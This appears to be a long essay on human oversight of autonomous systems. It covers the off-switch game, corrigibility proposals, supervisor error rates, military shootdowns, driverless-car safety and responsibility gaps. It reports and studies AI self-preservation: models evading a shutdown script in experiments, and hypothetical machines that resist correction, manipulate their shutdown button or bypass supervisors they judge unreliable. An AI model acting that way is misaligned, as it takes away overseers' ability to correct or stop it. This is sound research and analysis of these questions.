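Roboticist Ronald Arkin, who suggested that machines might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, argued in a 2015 magazine article that military robots could reduce civilian casualties and that calls for a ban were therefore premature. The robots would only have to do better than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear or anger. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a family whose car brakes late, whereas a robot could wait longer to see whether the car stopped, because its destruction would cost only money.

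Scharre agrees that soldiers make mistakes and commit atrocities. His case for a fail-safe is compatible with Arkin's claim because Arkin compares a machine with the soldier it would replace, while Scharre compares a machine on its own with the same machine under a person's control. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target in 5% of cases and a machine does so in 2%. A supervisor as good as the one in the first example would reduce the machine's error rate to 1.29% if the costs are equal.

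The effect of a human check also depends on what the person has the power to do. A soldier who can order a robot to fire can use it to commit a massacre, but one who can only veto its attacks cannot make it kill anyone it would not have attacked anyway. Arkin's worry about human fear and anger is therefore a much better argument against the power to fire than against a veto. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, gives a person roughly this kind of veto. It automatically marks off no-fire zones around friendly aircraft, and a person then confirms each target. A veto is still dangerous when people could die if the weapon doesn't fire, because a soldier who hesitates may let a rocket through.

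Arkin's claim is also a forecast, so it justifies research on such machines more than it justifies removing people from weapons already in service. Even if he proves right on average, some deaths will be hard to accept. In Defense One, Scharre imagines self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90%, but a human driver could easily have prevented the deaths that remain. About 30,000 people a year died on American roads when he was writing, so the cars would prevent 27,000 deaths a year and leave 3,000. Letting drivers take over might prevent all 3,000, but it would save no lives overall if drivers also caused one in nine of the deaths that the cars had avoided.

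### The off-switch game

So far the supervisor's controls have worked whenever she used them. A machine that pursues a goal, however, may achieve more of it by making sure that nobody can switch it off. This does not require a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell and three co-authors studied this incentive with a simple model. In their game, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give a robot the aim of maximising a human's utility, but leave it uncertain what that utility is. The game has two moves:

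1. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait.
2. If the robot waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

The action is worth *U* to the human, where *U* may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot has only the probabilities of the different values of *U*, and it picks the option with the highest expected value. The expected value of acting at once is the average of *U*, or E[*U*].

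A perfectly rational human who knows *U* will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, and its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The robot never does worse by waiting for the human's decision. If it considers both good and bad outcomes possible, waiting is strictly better, because the decision shows which case it is in.

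Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to *U* = +10 and 0.4 to *U* = −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

If the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, whichever way *U* turns out, she allows the good action with probability 1 − *e*, which adds 6(1 − *e*), and the bad one with probability *e*, which subtracts 4*e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*. This is 5 at an error rate of 10%, but 2 at 40%, the same as acting at once. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing her.

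The 40% equals the probability that the robot's plan is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks its plan is more likely good than bad, it should wait only if the human's error rate is below its own chance of being wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly concludes, for a wider range of beliefs, that whether to defer essentially depends on the robot's confidence in its own decision and in the human's. The break-even formula from the start of the section gives the same condition for a supervisor who is equally likely to err either way, with *d* = 1 − *e* and *f* = *e*. The company in the delivery example does this calculation before it hires a supervisor, while the robot in the off-switch game does it when deciding whether to let the human interfere.

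People may err less when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build this into a second version of the game. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means a less rational human. With *β* = 5, she errs about 45% of the time when *U* is +1 or −1, but about 12% when it is +10 or −10. In the worked case, waiting for her is worth about 4.8.

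If the robot's uncertainty about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

*σ*² × E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| × Pr(*C*).

Here *π*′(*U*) measures how quickly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choice depends on the action's value, and the second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is more uncertain and the human is more discerning.

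A human check can add harm when the person is not discerning enough to use it well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, while the toddler could not tell a real fault from a frightening noise. But a robot would use the same calculation to decide whether to ignore an engineer, with only the probabilities changed, so if those probabilities are wrong it could ignore an engineer it should obey.

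### When the robot has the wrong probabilities

Suppose the robot's plan has a 60% chance of being good, as before, but faulty design makes the robot estimate it at 99%. The human errs only 5% of the time. The robot calculates that acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so it bypasses her. With the true probabilities, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.5. The robot is therefore hardest to stop when it is most overconfident, which is also when it most needs to be stopped. A robot that underestimates the human's competence makes the same mistake.

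*The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes the general form of this objection to Carey, who argued that an agent with wrong initial beliefs about human values or rationality can keep resisting correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct. They add that designers cannot solve this by making every robot extremely uncertain, because such a robot would not know which plans were worth proposing. In their simulations, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when robots had more actions to choose from, which is a problem for general-purpose machines.

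In the basic game, the human is also the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot could learn *U* elsewhere, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. For example, a delivery drone that could look up a customer's preferences would have less reason to wait for the supervisor.

Robots may also have information that their supervisors lack. Suppose a supervisor orders a drone to land because it is drifting towards a hedge, but a sensor underneath the drone has detected a child. Landing would be wrong even by the supervisor's own standards, so a drone that served her interests would disobey. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses games in which each side may have such private information. It finds that giving either side more information can make the machine defer to the human more or less.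 Better screens for supervisors therefore do not guarantee that a machine will defer to them.

Even competent, well-informed people may have to worry about machines that resist them, because the machine decides who counts as incompetent. Engineers can test a supervisor's error rate, but they would also have to show that the machine's estimate of that rate was about right in situations that nobody had tested.

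### What corrigibility research adds

A different approach is to design machines that accept correction even when they calculate that it is a mistake. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes or builds new systems.

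Uncertainty about goals may not be enough to make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it work out how. The machine might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better and start drugging people. If the horrified programmers tried to switch it off, it would resist, because it was uncertain only about how to satisfy people, not about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

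Corrigibility therefore affects the detection rate in the break-even formula, which has so far depended only on the supervisor. A machine that blocked half of her interventions at random would halve both the good and the harm she does, so the threshold would stay the same. But a machine with a mistaken goal may resist mainly when she is right. Suppose it evades five out of six of her attempts to correct real errors but none of her mistaken overrides. Her effective detection rate falls from 60% to 10%, and the threshold at equal costs rises from 0.83% to about 4.8%, even though she notices as many errors as before.

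Soares and colleagues tried to solve a small part of the problem, the case of a machine with a shutdown button. Suppose the machine expects 100 units of utility from normal work. If shutting down on command yields only 50, the machine benefits from keeping people away from the button. If shutting down yields 150, it benefits from getting someone to press the button, perhaps by deliberately alarming the programmers. *Utility indifference* adjusts the reward so that the machine expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, and therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a press.

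Soares and colleagues found two flaws in this solution, which adjusts the machine's rewards so that shutdown is worth as much to it as normal operation. If the machine wrote software for construction equipment, it would not accept even a slight inconvenience to make the equipment obey the shutdown command, because the adjustment would make up for any loss. It might also press its own shutdown button to avoid bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 units for heads and nothing for tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The machine could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin shows tails. An unpressed button would then always mean heads, so normal operation would be worth 10, and the adjustment would make shutdown worth 10 too. The machine therefore builds the arm, although doing so does not make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues concluded that the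 problem was wide open.

Researchers have since proposed other solutions. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi has proved that a machine can meet corrigibility criteria without uncertainty about human preferences if it ranks its aims in strict order. Under such a ranking, no amount of success at a lower aim makes up for failure at a higher one. The proof concerns an idealised agent, and developers would still have to train a real system to behave like one. According to *The Veto Variable*, the researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful and thinks that training which rewards deference and penalises shutdown avoidance could plausibly make corrigibility stable.

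Another proposal, by Cullen and colleagues, trains agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. They tested it in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an example in which a run lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent often learns to press it and collect more coins. The new agent chooses each length half the time, however many coins are at stake, and does as well as it can within that length. It has no reason to resist shutdown, but it misses the extra coins when it chooses the shorter run. Thorstad calls such a loss of performance a "safety tax" and questions whether the danger justifies it.

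Thorstad is not convinced that machines would resist shutdown when it mattered most. He argues that an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so a machine that cared at all about human preferences would have reason to comply. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, and both depend on the assumption that the machine treats people as a good source of information. Thorstad's conclusion is also limited to shutdown in cases of existential catastrophe, while a supervisor needs her stop button to work in ordinary accidents too.

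The experimental evidence is mixed. In a study Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A stronger instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. A Google DeepMind team found that three leading models stopped resisting shutdown when the instructions also explained how to comply.

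Thorstad rightly objects that this was one task, that no serious harm was at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from a single model. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, a supervisor in an emergency may not have time to find the wording that works. *ShutdownMod* (2026) could broaden the evidence by inserting shutdown requests at different points in recordings of real work by AI agents. Fixed test scenarios can leak into training data, and a model trained on a test may comply with it without being any easier to stop elsewhere.

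## How well human supervisors catch errors

The example in the last section assumed, for illustration, that the drone supervisor caught 60% of bad choices. Whether real supervisors come close to that depends on their skill, how long they have been watching, and whether anything alerts them to the error. In recent experiments, people overseeing AI agents usually missed more than half of the errors that nothing pointed out to them.

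### Why watching a machine is hard

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". Engineers automate the routine part of a job, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that this gives people less of the experience they need to intervene well.

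Supervisors pay less attention when they should approve nearly every request. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

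Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop may partly reflect differences between testers. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and Anthropic was making the case for a product, an automatic check that replaces most human approvals and blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would miss most of them. If the drone supervisor caught errors at the testers' rate and wrongly overrode one good choice in 200, the drone would have to choose badly on more than about 3.5% of deliveries for her to reduce the number of errors.

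The experiment is also relevant to Amoroso and Tamburrini's claim that people and machines make different errors. The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers caught six of them. Adding the testers as a second check after the automatic one would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

People also tend to accept a machine's output when other evidence should override it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator and had to respond to changes on its gauges. Some had a computer that told them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to report a problem, these students noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer. When the computer recommended something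 that the gauges showed to be wrong, the students did it anyway in about 65% of cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own, which is the usual order when a supervisor approves what an agent proposes.

Supervisors' skills can also fade. A study published in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the tool, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 before the tool's introduction to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the fall. But if the tool caused it, the doctors became worse at checking the tool's work within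 months.

A supervisor who has stopped following events needs time to work out what is going on. In 2017 Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published a simulator study of 26 drivers whose car drove itself at 70 miles per hour and occasionally prompted them to take over. They took about 2 to 26 seconds to do so, and generally took longer when they had been reading. At that speed a car covers half a mile in 26 seconds. These requests were not urgent, and drivers react faster in an emergency, but they may take the wheel before they know which way to steer.

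### Checking the work of AI agents

AI agents present supervisors with finished work that usually looks right. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people who knew Python to each complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions.

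Participants readily identified the errors that the check flagged, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 it did not flag, or 39%. They were also poor judges of their own performance, so a company would have learned very little by asking its supervisors whether they were checking carefully enough. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed an error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

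Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who seldom did. Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught a silent error (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have been spent fixing it, so the difference doesn't prove that checking more slowly would have caught more errors.

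A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task straight after one with a flagged error, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied widely in difficulty, but the pattern is worrying for supervisors, who may go days between failures.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve supervision with better screens, using an agent that operates a web browser for its user. In their first study, twelve employees of a large technology firm used the existing display, which lists every step the agent takes. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in ten of twelve attempts.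 Another participant, ordering a pizza, believed a log that listed three items added to the basket when the agent had added two.

The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. With only twelve people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but it does suggest that a clear account of a machine's reasoning can make supervisors more confident without making their judgments more accurate.

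All of these people were doing tasks set by researchers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most experiments on oversight for using artificial tasks like these. A programmer working on her own company's software has more reason to care about mistakes and knows better what the code should do. She also has deadlines and may face hundreds of requests a day, so her detection rate could be higher or lower than in the laboratory.

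### Whether people and machines do better together

High detection rates are not enough for the safety argument, because a supervisor can catch many errors and still make the overall results worse than the machine's alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

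People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is more relevant to deciding whether to add a human supervisor to a machine, especially when the machine is better than the person.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an AI system that was right 73% of the time at two different tasks. In recognising birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. In spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to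 trust the machine and when to trust themselves. If so, human control becomes less valuable as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to catch and people become worse at identifying them.

These results don't apply equally to every kind of supervision. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. A supervisor who steps in only when something looks badly wrong has fewer chances to spoil good decisions. Average scores also count all mistakes equally, however much harm they do. The results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Combinations of people and AI did worse on tasks where people chose between fixed options, which includes approving or refusing a command, than on tasks where they created something.

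Most of those experiments predate today's AI systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents did nearly all the work of finding the papers and extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the earlier result is still notable, because the two sets of studies hardly overlap. Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, so dividing the work may be more promising than having people check everything.

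### What the Patriot crews knew

The crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had much more at stake than any volunteer in an experiment. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is an insider's account by John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the system since the 1970s and studied the accidents for the army. In a 1992 paper, he had warned that the army was relying too much on the Patriot's automatic mode, which fires unless somebody stops it. The engineers had adapted that mode from a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft are not a concern.

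The crew that shot down the British Tornado could see only the computer's interpretation of a radar signal, not the aircraft itself. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the Patriot's, so the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and they feared being hit if they waited.

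Commanders then put the launchers on standby to force a second look before the system fired. When electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only that the crews should prepare, but making the launchers ready removed the extra human check, and the first available one fired automatically. With no missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

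The army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, it said, he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews did what the army had trained them to do. The board also criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. The army had cut its crews' training and experience level after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriots had seemed to perform well. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to think that it is in many ways unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

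Stricter control carried its own risk. After the second accident, the US Air Force forbade Patriot crews to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. The batteries fired no more missiles during the invasion, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But missile attacks often leave too little time to ask for permission, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more enemy missiles came.

Accidents make human supervision look worse than it is. An operator who correctly refuses to fire leaves no wreckage and usually prompts no inquiry, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from two shootdowns. The inquiries are better evidence of how supervision fails. In both cases somebody could have stopped the machine, but nothing on the screen gave him a clear reason to do so. Hawley wants crews to learn from hard cases when to distrust the system, and does not conclude that armies should remove them.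 The army has since added exercises based on the 2003 accidents, though he considers the training still too short.

### Cars without a driver

Driverless taxis have no supervisor at the wheel, and Waymo, the largest American fleet, has now driven enough miles for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault. The intervals in the last column are based on Waymo's crash counts and assume that the human rates are exact.

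| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and published the data so that others can repeat the calculation. Its methods come from peer-reviewed papers. One of them, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), found that Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, with an interval of 87% to 99%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have, covering every company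 that reports driverless crashes to the American regulator. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but such a comparison cannot show how often the cars crash.

The human rates include drunk and distracted drivers, so an alert, sober driver would be harder to beat. The rates come from the same counties, and Waymo adjusts them for where its taxis drive within each city, but not for the time of day. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city streets that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to show a difference in deaths alone. That fits Kalra and Paddock's estimate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

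Even so, the figures are strong evidence that a car doesn't need a person at the wheel to be safe on these roads. If every Waymo had carried a supervising driver, those drivers would have had about three serious-injury crashes to prevent in 271 million miles, and other road users may have caused some of those. Even if the drivers had prevented all three, causing four others by grabbing the wheel at the wrong moment would have made the cars less safe overall.

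The crash rates do not show how the cars would perform without human help, because they all come from Waymo cars that can request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. Waymo says this service is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Remote workers avoid the boredom that makes other supervisors miss errors, because the car calls them when it needs help. But this works only if the car detects the problem, so a remote worker waiting for a call can do nothing about a pedestrian the car has failed to notice.

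### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

Requiring human supervision may do harm if supervisors miss most errors, because it can make a dangerous machine look safe. The technology-policy researcher Ben Green made this argument in 2022, after surveying 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. Worse, in his view, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can point to the official who reviews the results instead of defending its choice of a faulty tool, and that official may end up with the blame. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they proposed would work, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

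The strength of his argument depends on whether the agency would have used the tool without human oversight. Suppose a tool makes 100 harmful errors a year and an official catches 14 of them without adding any. If the agency would have used the tool anyway, the official prevents 14 harms. If the agency won approval only by promising that an official would check everything, the promise led to 86 harms that would not otherwise have happened. Weak oversight can therefore reduce the harm from a tool already in use, but increase harm when it is the reason a tool is approved.

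In a 2024 paper, Sarah Sterz and colleagues were more hopeful that human oversight could be designed well. They argued that an effective supervisor needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, control over her own actions, and intentions that fit the role. These conditions help explain the failures above. The Patriot crews had the power to stop a launch but lacked good information. Anthropic's testers could read the full text of a command and refuse it, but many had probably stopped reading the commands.

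Human supervision can be improved to some extent. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of its requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it submits. They may reject plans because of taste rather than safety, but people seem to think harder about a few large questions than about hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. This advice makes more sense if an automatic check handles the routine requests.

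Green and Sterz could agree that whoever relies on a supervisor should test her. The drone company could supervise a random half of its flights and compare the harm with that in the unsupervised half. This would measure her value directly, but accidents may be so rare that the result would take years. A quicker method is to plant errors. Airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many weapons they miss. The company could show its supervisor a fake landing spot every hour or so, and count the good spots she refuses as well as the bad ones she accepts. But it can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and according to the safety argument, she is most needed to catch unforeseen errors.

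## How autonomy may leave nobody responsible

A supervisor who misses most errors does little for safety, but she may still matter to the accountability argument, which requires only that somebody can fairly answer for what a machine does. If she could see an error and had time to stop it, she can fairly be blamed for letting it happen. If the company removes her, it is less clear whom to blame. Most of the dispute about the argument concerns its last premise, that without human control some harms will occur that no one person could have both foreseen and influenced.

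Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm for which no person is responsible, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. This excludes floods and landslides, for which nobody expects to find a culprit. Even a perfect investigation of a responsibility gap would find no culprit, whereas an unsolved crime has one who hasn't been identified. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum is to blame, even if the walker never finds out who it was.

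### What autonomy does to control and knowledge

Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily, meaning that the act originates in them and they know what they are doing. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) apply this idea to engineering by asking how far engineers control what a system does and understand how it does it. An engineer who gives a self-driving car the ability to overtake has decided what the car can do, but she may not know how it will use that ability behind a tractor on a wet road.

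Traditional engineering gives people a good deal of both. Engineers list the hazards, build in protection against them and test one vehicle, on the assumption that the others off the production line will behave the same way. That assumption fails for a system that keeps learning after its release. Suppose the delivery company buys a thousand identical drones, and each adjusts its choice of landing spots to the district where it works. After a year the drones all behave differently, and the company has tested none of them in their present state. If one lowers a parcel onto a dog, the engineers may be unable to tell whether they designed it badly or it learned something wrong in its district.

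Porter and colleagues point out that people can deserve blame for failing to find out whether they will do harm. A driver who runs a red light, for example, is not excused because nobody told her about red lights. The knowledge condition therefore covers what a person should have known as well as what she knew. Control comes in degrees, since anyone who delegates a job, even to another person, gives up some of it. Autonomy reduces both control and knowledge, but it creates a responsibility gap only if everyone has too little of one or the other to be blamed fairly.

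### Matthias on machines that learn

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from how responsibility passes from a machine's maker to its user. An operating manual describes what the machine will do, and a person who uses the machine accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, its maker is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, so someone who burns down his house with one is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

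Nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour changes after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, and then runs into a small child. The makers could say that their learning methods were sound and that they could not have predicted what the machines would learn. A machine that learns by trial and error while it works must make errors to improve, so its creator has to permit some of them, whereas a conventional programmer would try to remove them all before release.

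Matthias, who is often cited in support of human control, did not think supervision would close the responsibility gap. Some machines act too fast for a human supervisor or have better information than she does. Others do work for which no expert is available. A program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, for example, would be unnecessary if a specialist could check every result. Matthias also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that morality and the law needed new ways of dealing with the gap.

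Not all of Matthias's examples support his argument. He admits in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for selling it without a proper warning. In another case, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, because visibility is poor and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. This case involves no machine learning, so if it is acceptable that nobody is responsible here, he needs to explain why it is unacceptable when a machine errs because of what it has learned. His best answer is that learning machines will make such losses much more common and will cause them in everyday life.

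Matthias quickly dismisses the idea that statistics can help settle who is responsible. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts perform within 1% of the best possible result, but he argues that this guarantees nothing about a particular lift. Several of his critics disagree because they think someone who knows the odds and goes ahead anyway may know enough to be held responsible.

### Sparrow's argument by elimination

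In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks whom a court should try for a war crime that no human chose to commit. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has not mistaken them for anyone else, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that their deaths would frighten others. A human pilot who did this would face charges.

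Programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes over the responsibility. A weapon that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither encouraged nor predicted. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, whom it would be unfair to blame for what their children do after leaving home.

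Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An artillery officer is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place because she accepted that risk when she gave the order to fire. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning might apply to a merely unpredictable weapon, but thinks it fails for one that chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence such a weapon but do not determine what it does, so as weapons become more autonomous, it becomes less fair to punish her for their choices.

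The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that a morally responsible agent must be a possible target of punishment, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or scrap it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering moved people as human suffering does. They would also have to feel that they had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A robot that could be punished in this sense would be a moral person, so there would be no point in sending it to war in place of soldiers, because its death would matter as much as theirs. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

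Sparrow needs to show that a machine can be too independent for anyone else to be responsible for it and still not be responsible itself. He points to child soldiers. They make real choices, so the adults who sent them do not control them, but they do not understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow also argues that someone must be responsible for killing in war. He says that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons they were killed. The laws of war also need people to apply to, since a rule against attacking civilians presupposes someone who chooses the targets, and a court cannot prosecute a crime without a defendant. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which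 nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that make it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical, because it would wrong either the people they killed or the officer blamed for something she did not control. Unlike Matthias, who wanted new rules for machines that society would keep using, he wants armies to do without these weapons. He accepts that having a human approve each attack would avoid the problem for now. But he expects armies to drop this requirement as battles become faster, because weapons that wait for approval will lose to weapons that don't, and because enemies can jam the link to the operator. Human approval also may not settle who is responsible. If a fighter pilot fires at an icon that a computer has wrongly marked as hostile,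 it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame.

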